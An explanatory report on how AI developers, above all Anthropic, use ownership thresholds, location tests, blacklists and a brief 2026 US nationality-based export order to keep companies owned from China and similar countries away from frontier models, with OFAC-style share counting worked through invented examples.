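# Do Ownership Thresholds Keep Adversary-Linked Companies Away from Frontier AI Models?

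## What an ownership threshold is and how it reached AI services

An ownership threshold is a rule that treats a company as restricted once restricted owners hold a stated share of it, usually half. The US Treasury has published such a rule for its sanctions since 2008. In September 2025 Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, applied a similar rule to its AI services. It announced that it would no longer serve companies controlled by owners in China and other places where it does not sell, wherever those companies operate.

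The rule concerns access to frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. A frontier model normally runs on computers that belong to its developer or a cloud company, and customers send it requests over the internet without ever holding a copy. The developer can therefore refuse a customer or cut one off later, which a chip seller cannot easily do once the chip has shipped. To block adversary-linked companies (those owned, controlled or directed by someone in a country the rule-maker treats as an adversary), the developer has to know which of its customers they are, and how much it knows about a customer depends on how that customer gets access.

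### How customers reach a model

The simplest route is a subscription, which a person opens on a website or in an app and pays for monthly. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* listed what the company collects from such a user: name, email address, phone number, payment details, and technical data from the device, including a location inferred from its internet address. According to Anthropic's help page *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, the user must also be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one. None of this concerns the user's employer, so if an engineer pays for a personal subscription and uses it at work, Anthropic has no record of the company that benefits.

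A business that wants to build Claude into its own software uses Anthropic's API (application programming interface), which lets its programs send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. The business accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which allow it to offer the resulting product to its own customers, so the people typing the requests may work for another firm. Anthropic checks the identity of some businesses, in what it describes as a rollout for "a few use cases". According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an organisation being checked gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and one person shows a government photo ID. Anthropic does not ask for the names of shareholders.

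Many companies prefer to buy Claude through a cloud platform where they already rent computing power. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a first-time customer for Anthropic's models fills in a single form. AWS's *Request access to models* lists the fields as company name, website, industry, intended use, and whether the users are inside or outside the company. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form. Other accounts in the same AWS organisation inherit that access, and customers who connect through an entry point called bedrock-mantle do not have to fill in the form.

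Anthropic is still the legal seller on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, and the customer accepts Anthropic's terms. But AWS does not pass prompts or outputs to the model's developer, according to its *Data retention* policy. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps them for up to 30 days and may review them itself, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to those models. So if a customer pastes in an internal memo that names its Chinese parent company, an Amazon reviewer might see the name, but Anthropic's staff could not.

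AWS also offers Claude Platform on AWS, in which Anthropic itself processes the content. A customer following AWS's *Set up your account* tells Anthropic the organisation's name, entity type, country and intended use. The Bedrock form does not collect a country, but the country given here is the customer's own, not its owner's.

### A customer and its owners

Those two countries can be different. In an invented example, Brightquay, a Singapore software company with 40 engineers, wants to use Claude.

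| Company or person | Place | Role or holding |
|---|---|---|
| Brightquay | Singapore | The customer |
| Brightquay's founders | Singapore | 25% of Brightquay |
| Ms Lim, a company-services agent | Singapore | 15% of Brightquay, on behalf of Longshan |
| Palmgrove Holdings | British Virgin Islands | 60% of Brightquay |
| Longshan Group | Shenzhen, China | 100% of Palmgrove |
| Mr Shen | Shenzhen, China | 80% of Longshan |

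A **subsidiary** is a company that another company controls, normally by holding most of its shares. Brightquay is a subsidiary of Palmgrove, which is a subsidiary of Longshan. Longshan is the **ultimate parent**, the company at the top of the chain. Mr Shen is Longshan's **beneficial owner**, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on the register. Palmgrove is a **shell company**, a registered company with little or no business of its own. It has no staff, sells nothing and exists to hold shares. Shell companies are legal and common, and many serve routine tax or administrative purposes, but they can also hide who is behind a transaction. Ms Lim is a **nominee**, meaning that she is the registered holder of shares that actually belong to Longshan.

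Longshan therefore has 75% of Brightquay, 60% through Palmgrove and 15% through Ms Lim. Someone who looks up Brightquay's shareholders in Singapore finds the founders, Ms Lim, and a company in the British Virgin Islands, but no Chinese name.

Brightquay could also fill in every form described above truthfully. It would give its legal name, a Singaporean address and registration number, and Singapore as its country, and the founder who takes the selfie has a Singaporean passport. Anthropic would verify the customer correctly without learning about Longshan.

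### Anthropic's rule of September 2025

Anthropic's restrictions used to depend on location. For example, its terms for customers on Google's cloud allowed use only in the countries and regions Anthropic supported (Anthropic, 2024). Brightquay, working from Singapore, would have met that condition.

In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025), Anthropic wrote that companies from restricted places had kept using its services, sometimes through subsidiaries they had incorporated in other countries, and described this as a gap. Anthropic uses "unsupported region" to mean a country or territory where it does not offer its services, and gave China as its example.

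Anthropic's main argument was that companies under the control of authoritarian states face laws that can force them to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they find this hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff personally think. An ownership test suits this argument fairly well, because the argument is about who can give orders to whom. If officials in Shenzhen press Longshan, Longshan can instruct Palmgrove, and Palmgrove normally has the votes to choose Brightquay's directors. Anthropic feared that such subsidiaries would use Claude to build applications that ended up serving military and intelligence services.

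Anthropic also worried that these companies would speed up their own AI development through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. This reason fits an ownership rule less closely, because a company can get those outputs through an account held by a company it does not own. Anthropic's current commercial terms already forbid every customer, whatever its country, from training competing models on Claude without approval. An ownership rule can add to this by shutting out in advance companies that Anthropic considers likely to break that ban. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rule too. Its announcement openly mentions the prospect of these firms competing globally with technology companies from the United States and allied countries, of which Anthropic is one.

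Anthropic bars any organisation whose owners place it under "control from jurisdictions where our products are not permitted". The ban includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

The word "includes" matters a good deal. On a natural reading, crossing 50% is enough to exclude a company, and staying below 50% is not enough to clear it, because the broad form still applies. The narrow form also has edges of its own:

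- A joint venture in which a Chinese company holds exactly half falls outside it, since half is not more than half.
- "Indirectly" carries the test up through Palmgrove to Longshan, so an offshore shell company in the middle makes no difference on paper.
- The owner has to be a company with its headquarters in an unsupported region. If Mr Shen held Palmgrove in his own name, with no Longshan in between, the chain would contain no such company, and only the broad form could reach Brightquay.

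Anthropic did not define control for the broad form or list signs to look for. Whoever applies the rule can settle the easy cases with arithmetic but must use judgement for the rest.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that Anthropic's rule applies to customers on cloud platforms as well as direct customers. It also cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, the lawyer Nicholas Cook called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. Not all of Anthropic's competitors followed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that both companies had confirmed supplying the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

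### The rule as a contract term

Anthropic's rule is a contract term that customers accept, not a law. The current commercial terms contain no ownership percentage, but they incorporate a separate Supported Regions Policy and require customers to comply with it. Anthropic may suspend an account if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking that policy, and it may end the contract on 30 days' notice for a material breach that the customer does not fix. A company that breaks only Anthropic's rule mainly risks losing the service. US export controls and sanctions apply separately and carry their own penalties.

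The terms also give Anthropic limited help in finding out who owns a customer. A customer must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and its use of the service, but the clause ties this duty to the Usage Policy rather than the Supported Regions Policy and does not mention shareholders. The customer's warranties do not cover who owns it. Anthropic can presumably still ask about ownership and decline to serve anyone who refuses to answer, since either side may end the contract for convenience.

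Anthropic revised the regional policy in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that the new version took effect on 12 November and excludes people and businesses in unsupported areas, as well as overseas companies controlled from those areas. Access from an unsupported area can also lead to an identity check. Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026) reported that any organisation registered or headquartered outside the supported places is ineligible, as are all its staff, even those who work in a supported country, such as a Longshan engineer in Paris. Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, so its report should be used with some care.

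Sputnik also reported that the policy lists supported places and treats all others as unsupported. Besides China and Russia, it named Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen as absent from the list. The policy therefore reaches beyond the countries most people would call adversaries. For example, a Dubai subsidiary of a Yemeni trading company raises few of the concerns Anthropic set out in 2025, but the rule covers it on the same terms as Brightquay. Both reports describe tests of control, location or headquarters, while the 50% figure comes from the 2025 announcement.

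### Where the 50% figure comes from

Anthropic did not explain why it chose half, but American compliance departments already knew the number. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions, keeps a list of blocked persons, the people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. Under the OFAC 50 Percent Rule, set out in *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), any entity in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, is itself blocked, even if its name appears on no list. The 2014 text replaced guidance posted on OFAC's website on 14 February 2008. OFAC also advised caution with companies in which blocked persons hold a significant stake below half, or which they may control by other means, since it might later list those companies or take enforcement action. This is a clear precedent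 for Anthropic's pairing of a number with a broader concern about control.

Anthropic's rule resembles OFAC's but is harder to apply. A bank following OFAC's rule checks whether anyone on a list of names owns its customer. Under Anthropic's rule, every company headquartered in an unsupported region counts as a restricted owner. That includes millions of firms in China alone, and nobody publishes a list of them to check against a customer's shareholders. OFAC's rule also has the force of law, while a model developer relies on a contract and whatever information its sign-up forms collect.

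Whether ownership thresholds keep adversary-linked companies away from frontier models depends on three things, and a threshold can succeed on one and fail on another. The first is whether the rule covers the right companies, so that it excludes Brightquay but spares a firm whose Chinese shareholder has no say in what it does. The second is whether a provider can apply the rule when the customer's documents trace ownership only as far as Singapore and the owner is two companies further up. The third is whether Longshan would still get the model if Anthropic closed Brightquay's account.

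## Choosing the test: location, nationality, blacklist or ownership

AI providers and the US government have tried four tests for deciding which companies a rule covers: the user's location, the user's nationality, whether the company is on a government blacklist, and who owns the company. The choice matters a lot because the tests give different results for most customers.

In the comparison below, the location test excludes anyone in mainland China. The nationality test excludes everyone who is not American, as a US government order did in June 2026. The blacklist is a Pentagon list. The ownership test is Anthropic's 50% rule, applied on the generous assumption that the provider knows who the owners are. All the customers except Alibaba's Singapore arm are invented.

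| Customer | Location | Nationality | Blacklist | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightquay in Singapore, 75% owned by Longshan of Shenzhen | Served | Refused | Served | Refused |
| Alibaba's Singapore arm | Served | Refused | Served, unless the rule extends to subsidiaries | Refused |
| Shanghai office of a German car-parts maker | Refused | Refused | Served | Served |
| Canadian engineer at a company in Ohio | Served | Refused | Served | Served |
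| Delaware company with American staff, wholly owned by Longshan | Served | Served | Served | Refused |

Real rules often combine tests. Anthropic applies a location test alongside its ownership test, for example, so it would refuse the Shanghai office too.

### Location

Location is the easiest test to apply, because the provider can estimate fairly well where a request comes from using the internet address, phone number and billing details it already collects.

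OpenAI and Google both start from location. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but accepts some Chinese-owned customers elsewhere if it can apply its safeguards and monitor for abuse there. Google offers its AI tools in Singapore and Hong Kong, under usage policies that forbid distillation. Hong Kong is part of China and subject to Beijing's national security law, so a company using a location test must still decide whether to treat Hong Kong like the mainland.

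In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they were supplying AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The US government has accused all three parent companies of working with China's military, according to *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, OODA Loop's digest of the newspaper's article. The sales were legal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* reports that US rules restricted access from China but did not broadly cover the overseas subsidiaries of listed firms.

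Alibaba did not need to hide behind a shell company or a nominee, because a location test does not take parent companies into account. Chinese companies also have ordinary reasons to be in Singapore. Fortune (2026) describes Singapore as a common first step for Chinese firms going global, and reports that they offer AI researchers with doctorates $150,000 to $273,000 a year to work there. One supplier told Fortune that researchers at some of its Chinese customers cannot leave China without telling the government, so those customers need an office abroad with local staff. A Singapore address is therefore weak evidence that a company is trying to get around a rule, even though it does let the company avoid a rule based on location.

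The same gap exists for chips. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, on Nvidia processors owned by foreign companies. This kept them within the letter of US export rules. An ownership test has to apply to a data centre's customers to catch this arrangement, because the Chinese companies were only tenants.

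A location test also catches some companies that have no adversary owner, such as the German firm with an office in Shanghai. Refusing that firm achieves little if the rule is meant to deny technology to Chinese competitors. But if the worry is that Chinese officials can order people to cooperate, they can reach staff in Shanghai whoever owns the company.

Google told the Financial Times that geographical restrictions alone cannot prevent distillation, because sophisticated actors can get around them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*.

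### Blacklists

The Pentagon's blacklist, called the 1260H list after the section of a 2021 defence law that created it, names companies that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military. It mainly restricts what the Pentagon itself may buy. It does not forbid American companies from selling AI services to the listed firms, and US law contained no general ban on supplying AI software to Chinese companies when the Financial Times published its findings. An access rule based on the list would therefore need to include its own ban.

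A provider applying a blacklist needs only the customer's legal name, which it can check against the list automatically. This makes the test quick and fairly predictable, but it catches only companies that officials have already investigated and named. Longshan is on no list, so the test would miss both it and Brightquay. It would also miss a newly registered company, or a listed company's subsidiary if the subsidiary had its own name and the rule covered only the names on the list.

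The obvious fix is to extend the list to companies that listed firms own, as OFAC does with its list of blocked persons. This creates an ownership test with a short list of restricted owners. A provider using it would refuse Alibaba's Singapore arm but still serve Brightquay. The test is much easier to run than Anthropic's rule because the restricted owners are on a published list, as OFAC's are. A provider that mainly worries about the largest Chinese technology groups might reasonably settle for it.

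### Nationality: the order of June 2026

The US government tried a nationality test on frontier models in June 2026, and it lasted less than three weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two models with similar technical foundations. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safety restrictions, and Claude Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called the government's restriction the first export control to target specific AI models.

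At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a Commerce Department licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's account. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

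Officials do not seem to have designed the order to keep out Chinese-owned companies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says an American company had told the government about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) identified that company as Amazon. However, Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* relayed a report, from one unnamed source, that officials suspected a China-linked group had reached Mythos 5.

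If so, the test was far broader than the suspicion behind it. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to every foreigner. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a person counted as foreign unless they were a US citizen or lawful resident, and a company counted as foreign unless it was incorporated in the United States. So the order shut out a Canadian engineer in Ohio, while a Delaware company with American staff would have counted as American even if Longshan owned all of it. As a way of finding adversary-linked companies, the test was both too broad and too narrow.

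**Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign.** Serving even one foreigner without a licence could breach the order, and to comply selectively Anthropic would have had to separate Americans from foreigners that same evening. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people over what it considered a narrow flaw.

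Anthropic had already announced in April, according to Gizmodo, that it planned to check some users' identities with photo ID and a selfie. These checks would not have reliably shown who counted as foreign under the order. A driver's licence does not normally establish citizenship. A foreign passport is not enough either, since an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United States did not count as foreign. Anthropic would have needed immigration papers as well.

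Collecting such documents also carries risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that companies face penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation under an Illinois law if they collect facial data without proper consent, and that Facebook settled a class action under that law for $650 million in 2021.

Business customers were the larger difficulty. According to Techzine, the privacy policy that provided for these checks did not apply to business subscriptions. Anthropic also does not normally deal with the people who use products that businesses build on Claude, so it could only have asked each business to check its own staff and users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal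 controls for this purpose.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that partly restored access to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The named organisations were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

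The government had switched from testing each person's nationality to approving organisations by name, and each approved organisation decided which of its staff got access. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement for its GPT-5.6 model, first releasing it only to vetted partners at the government's request. A list of approved customers is the strictest approach, since a company like Brightquay stays out until someone decides to let it in. It can work for a few dozen or perhaps a few hundred organisations, but not for a model that the public can sign up for in a minute.

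The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations while Anthropic worked with the government to widen access, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was aligned with US interests (Bove, 2026). There was no mention of a new way to check nationality. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic never sorted its customers by nationality during the episode.

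The lack of notice caused some of this failure. With six months to prepare, Anthropic could have collected documents from its direct subscribers and kept serving most of the Americans among them. More time would have helped less with the users behind business accounts, because each business adds its own customers to the number of people to check.

An ownership test is easier to apply to Brightquay because Anthropic has to identify only the owners of one company, rather than 40 engineers and everyone who uses their software. This advantage disappears when the customer is a person with a private subscription, since there is no company to look up. It also shrinks if the rule covers staff as well as companies, as Anthropic's revised regional policy reportedly does, because Anthropic would have to know every user's employer to apply the rule fully.

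The order raised a legal problem that would also affect a government ownership test. Export controls apply to exports, and it is unclear whether answering a prompt over the internet is one, because the user never receives the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau explicit power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

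A private provider does not have this problem because it can generally choose its customers by contract. This is one reason ownership rules for AI models came from a company first.

### Should ownership decide access?

With an ownership test, a provider can refuse the Chinese-owned company in Singapore and still serve the Canadian in Ohio. But the provider has to find out who owns the customer, information that the usual sign-up forms do not collect. The test also misses influence that does not come through shares. The leading AI companies disagree about whether it is the right test even when the facts are known.

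Anthropic's case rests mainly on Beijing's power to give orders to a subsidiary through its Chinese parent. China ordered the unwinding of the sale of Manus, an AI company of Chinese origin with operations in Singapore, according to The Executive Brief's *Singapore courts OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic, but Washington and Beijing complicate "neutral"*. This is some evidence for Anthropic's premise that a foreign address does not put a company beyond Beijing's control. It is weaker support for using ownership as the test, because a government can also put pressure on founders, staff and relatives who live in China, whether or not they own shares.

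Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, regards export controls as the main tool for slowing China's progress in AI. He thinks companies based in China should not have the most advanced models, whatever country they log in from. His argument does not depend on coercion or misuse, so better monitoring would not resolve his objection. If Alibaba's programmers in Singapore work faster with an American model, Alibaba gains, and in his view that is already a harm.

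McGuire's argument depends on how much Alibaba loses when it is refused access to American models. Chinese companies have models of their own. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese developer Knowledge Atlas, known as Z.ai, released a new version of its open-source model within days of the Fable shutdown, and that its shares rose by more than 30%. A Chinese company that is refused therefore loses the difference between the best American model and the best alternative it can get. That difference may be large for the hardest work, such as AI research, and close to nothing for translating product descriptions. So McGuire's case is strongest for the most capable models, which is how he frames it, and gives little reason to apply an ownership test to older or cheaper ones.

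OpenAI disagrees with the approach. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the Financial Times. Nationality here means that of a company's owners, and "alone" means ownership could still count as one warning sign among several. OpenAI's alternative is to serve some of these companies where it can supervise them, and to act on what they do. That approach can distinguish a Chinese-owned shopping site that uses the model to answer customers' questions from a Chinese-owned AI laboratory, whereas an ownership rule treats them the same.

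In the one public case that tests supervision, OpenAI suspended API access in June 2026 for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and reported the activity to the US government. OpenAI disclosed this after the Financial Times contacted it. The case shows that supervision can catch a customer and stop further use, but OpenAI could not take back the outputs that had already left. An ownership test would have refused openly Alibaba-owned accounts at the start. But one case is little evidence of how often Chinese-owned customers misbehave, and OpenAI has not published the number it serves without trouble.

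Anthropic's stricter rule did not keep Alibaba away from Claude either. Anthropic told Congress that it believed Alibaba had reached the model through thousands of fake accounts, and an ownership test cannot catch an account that conceals who is behind it. The fair comparison is between OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's monitoring plus an ownership rule. The ownership rule helps when a customer signs up under its real name, as the Singapore arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent apparently did.

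Google relies on its usage policies, which ban distillation by any customer, so it does not have to decide which customers are Chinese. This approach is well suited to distillation but does much less about Anthropic's other concern, that a customer's work will end up serving Chinese military or intelligence services, since Google may see nothing wrong in the prompts at the time. Google admits that determined users can get around geographical limits. They can also get around usage policies, which work only if someone notices the breach.

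Alibaba disputes the accusation and has asked a US court to remove it from the 1260H list. It calls the Pentagon's decision "arbitrary and capricious", a standard ground in American law for overturning an official decision that lacks a reasoned basis. If Alibaba wins, access rules that rely on the list will no longer exclude it. Anthropic would still refuse Alibaba because the company has its headquarters in China, a test that requires no finding about military ties.

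This makes an ownership rule harder to challenge than a blacklist, but also harsher. The Pentagon must be able to defend in court its reasons for naming Alibaba. Even if Longshan showed that it had never dealt with the Chinese military, Anthropic's rule would still apply to it. A government that wrote the same test into law could soften it by letting companies apply for a licence, as export controls usually do. Anthropic could also offer exceptions, though its 2025 announcement did not describe a way to apply for one.

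All three companies forbid distillation and refuse at least some users because of where they are. They disagree about a fairly narrow group of customers, Chinese-owned companies outside China that use their real names and have not, so far, done anything wrong. A provider willing to wait for evidence of misuse can serve these companies and monitor them. A provider that considers the risk too great to wait needs an ownership test, because a location test lets them in, a blacklist covers only the well-known ones, and a nationality test also excludes most of the world.

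## Setting the percentage and counting the shares

A provider that chooses an ownership test must also decide how large a stake excludes a customer and how to count stakes held through other companies. The counting method gets less attention than the percentage but can matter just as much. Suppose, ignoring Ms Lim's shares, that Longshan owned only 60% of Palmgrove, a Malaysian investor owned the rest, and Palmgrove still owned 60% of Brightquay. One common method counts Palmgrove's whole 60% stake in Brightquay as Longshan's, because Longshan owns a majority of Palmgrove. Another multiplies the two stakes, which gives Longshan 36% of Brightquay. Under a 50% rule, the provider would refuse Brightquay if it used the first method and serve it if it used the second.

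### How OFAC counts

OFAC's guidance and its published answers to frequently asked questions set out a full counting method. It works in steps:

1. Start with the blocked persons, and add up the stakes they hold directly in a company.
2. If the total is 50% or more, treat that company as blocked too.
3. Count everything the newly blocked company owns, in full, as a blocked holding.
4. Repeat down the chain until no further company reaches 50%.

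OFAC's answers define owning a company "indirectly" as owning it through companies that blocked persons already own by half or more. If blocked persons hold less than half of a company, its shares in other companies therefore don't count as theirs.

OFAC began adding together the stakes of different blocked persons, as in step 1, with its August 2014 guidance. Before then, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra, a company was free to trade even if two blocked persons each held 30% of it. Blocked persons do not have to be related or act together for their stakes to be combined.

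This method can give odd results. If X, a blocked person, owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B, OFAC blocks B, although X is entitled to only a quarter of B's profits. After five such steps, X would be entitled to about 3% of the last company's profits, and OFAC would still block that company. But if X owns 49% of A and 49% of B, and A and B each own half of company C, X is entitled to 49% of C's profits, yet OFAC counts X's stake in C as zero.

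The step-by-step count treats the shares a company owns as a single block, because whoever holds most of that company can normally decide how it votes them. Multiplying the percentages down the chain instead measures who gets the money. The two reasons for restricting Chinese-owned companies therefore support different methods. Anthropic's argument about coercion concerns who can give orders, which suits the step-by-step count. Chris McGuire argues that a Chinese group gains whenever its programmers use a better model. His argument is about who benefits, and multiplication comes closer to measuring that.

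In its answers, OFAC says its rule covers ownership and not control, so a company run by a blocked person is not automatically blocked if that person owns less than half of it. OFAC noted in 2014 that a few sanctions programmes, such as the one on Cuba, also cover entities based on control. According to the law firm Davis Polk, OFAC later treated a US-based trust as blocked under the general rule because a blocked person could direct it, even though that person did not have a 50% interest. The firm considers this in tension with OFAC's own guidance.

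### The same chains under Anthropic's wording

Anthropic's 2025 wording covers stakes held by "companies headquartered in unsupported regions" but includes no method for adding those stakes up or tracing them down a chain of ownership. In the table below, X and Y stand for blocked persons under OFAC's rule and for companies headquartered in Shenzhen under Anthropic's. All the other companies are in regions Anthropic supports.

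| Holdings | OFAC's count | Multiplied | Anthropic's "more than 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A, which owns 50% of B | 50% of B: blocked | 25% | Allowed |
| X owns 25% each of A and B, which each own half of C | 0% of C: not blocked | 25% | Allowed |
| X owns half of a joint venture | 50%: blocked | 50% | Allowed |
| X owns 51% of A, which owns 51% of B | 51% of B: blocked | 26% | Refused if Anthropic counts in steps, allowed if it multiplies |
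| X owns 30% of B directly, and 40% of A, which owns the other 70% of B | 30% of B: not blocked | 58% | Allowed if Anthropic counts in steps, refused if it multiplies |
| X and Y each own 30% of A | 60%: blocked | 60% | Refused if Anthropic adds the stakes, allowed if it does not |

"Allowed" here means only that the percentage does not exclude the company. Anthropic could still refuse it under the broader ban on control from unsupported regions.

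Joint ventures are the easiest of these gaps to close. Partners often split a venture 50-50 so that neither can outvote the other, which puts these companies exactly at the threshold. A rule-maker worried about a Chinese partner getting a frontier model through the venture should include them, because the partner does not need a majority to benefit. Anthropic's wording leaves them out, and there is a case for that, since a partner with half can block decisions but cannot make them alone.

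The plural "companies" suggests that Anthropic would add separate stakes together, but the wording is ambiguous. Anthropic's coercion argument supports adding the stakes of two Chinese shareholders, since Beijing can put pressure on both. It doesn't support adding a Chinese company's 26% to a Yemeni company's 26%, because neither government could direct a majority of the shares. A provider that adds up every holding from unsupported regions would still refuse a company with those two shareholders.

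The 2025 wording was also silent on owners who are people rather than companies. The policy in force since 12 November 2026, which Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced in October, seems to cover them, though press accounts of it differ:

- Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) describes a ban on companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly.
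- Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) describes direct or indirect majority control by persons from those places.
- EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes a majority stake or control by people or organisations there.

On all three accounts, Mr Shen could no longer escape the rule by holding Palmgrove in his own name. The accounts differ on smaller stakes. A 40% holding is not a majority, but it can give control if the other shares are spread among many small holders. Kommersant and EconoTimes report that Anthropic called the update a clarification of existing rules, which suggests that the company already read its policy this way.

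Counting people also requires deciding where a person is from. A Chinese citizen who has lived in Toronto for ten years might own 60% of a Canadian start-up. EconoTimes's phrase "people there" would exclude this founder, while "people from unsupported regions" might not. American rules differ on this too. The Treasury's rules on outbound investment, in force since January 2025, use citizenship and permanent residence, so they count the founder as Chinese. The Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data, in force since April 2025, does not, because it goes by where a person primarily lives. Many technology companies have founders who emigrated, and a provider that sets no rule for them will have to decide case by case.

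### Why other US rules use 20%, 25% or 50%

Congress and US agencies have written several ownership tests aimed at China and other adversaries, and they have not agreed on a number.

| Rule | Line | Whose stakes count |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok law (2024) | At least 20% | People and companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, added together |
| Energy Department guidance on foreign entities of concern (2024) | 25% or more of board seats, votes or equity | The governments of those four countries, added together |
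| Clean-energy tax credits (2025) | 25% for one owner, 40% for several together | Certain foreign entities, including companies that a covered government or its citizens control |
| Justice Department bulk-data rule (2025) | 50% or more | Countries of concern and persons tied to them, added together |
| Treasury outbound-investment rules (2025) | At least 50% of votes, board votes or equity | Chinese persons, companies and government bodies, added together |

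The TikTok law, formally the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, has the lowest threshold, at 20%. The statute gives no reason for that figure. ByteDance later kept 19.9% of TikTok's American business. The low threshold does limited damage because the law covers very few companies. It names ByteDance and TikTok, and it reaches another large app company only after the President has determined that the company is a significant national security threat. A model provider, by contrast, would have to apply the 20% test to thousands of customers a week.

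The Energy Department wrote its guidance for battery subsidies, to define which companies Congress had excluded as "owned by, controlled by, or subject to" the direction of certain governments. It set the threshold at 25% because it judged that a government could control a company without a majority. When one company owns half or more of another, the department counts a stake in the first as an equal stake in the second. For smaller holdings, it multiplies the percentages. This changes the result for the second chain in the earlier table. If X were a Chinese state fund with 25% each of A and B, and those two owned half of C each, the department would count the fund as holding exactly 25% of C and exclude C, while OFAC would count none of the fund's stake.

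But only government stakes count towards the 25%. If Longshan is a private company with no state shareholders, its 75% stake in Brightquay does not make Brightquay a foreign entity of concern. **The guidance's threshold is half of Anthropic's, yet it would not cover a company that Anthropic would refuse under its own rule.** Rule-makers who borrow a percentage from another law should also check whose shares that law counts.

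The clean-energy tax law of 2025 sensibly sets a higher ownership threshold for several owners combined than for one. A single owner with 25% may well have a strong influence on the company, while five unrelated owners with 5% each probably do not.

The two 50% rules follow OFAC's approach, as did the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, now suspended. The Justice Department deliberately chose a test that compliance staff already knew from sanctions work. Familiarity matters a lot because a wide range of ordinary businesses have to apply its rule, which forbids or restricts giving certain foreign parties access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. The Treasury's outbound rules restrict American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. Investors can ask to see a company's shareholder records before investing, so the test is easier for them to apply than for a provider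 whose customers sign up online.

The Justice Department's rule also shows that the ownership percentage may not decide whether a company is covered. The rule automatically covers only foreign companies. Tencent has owned all of Riot Games, the Los Angeles developer of *League of Legends*, since 2015, but because Riot is an American company, the rule doesn't cover it unless the department designates it by name. Anthropic's 50% test would clearly exclude it.

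### Real companies at 25% and 50%

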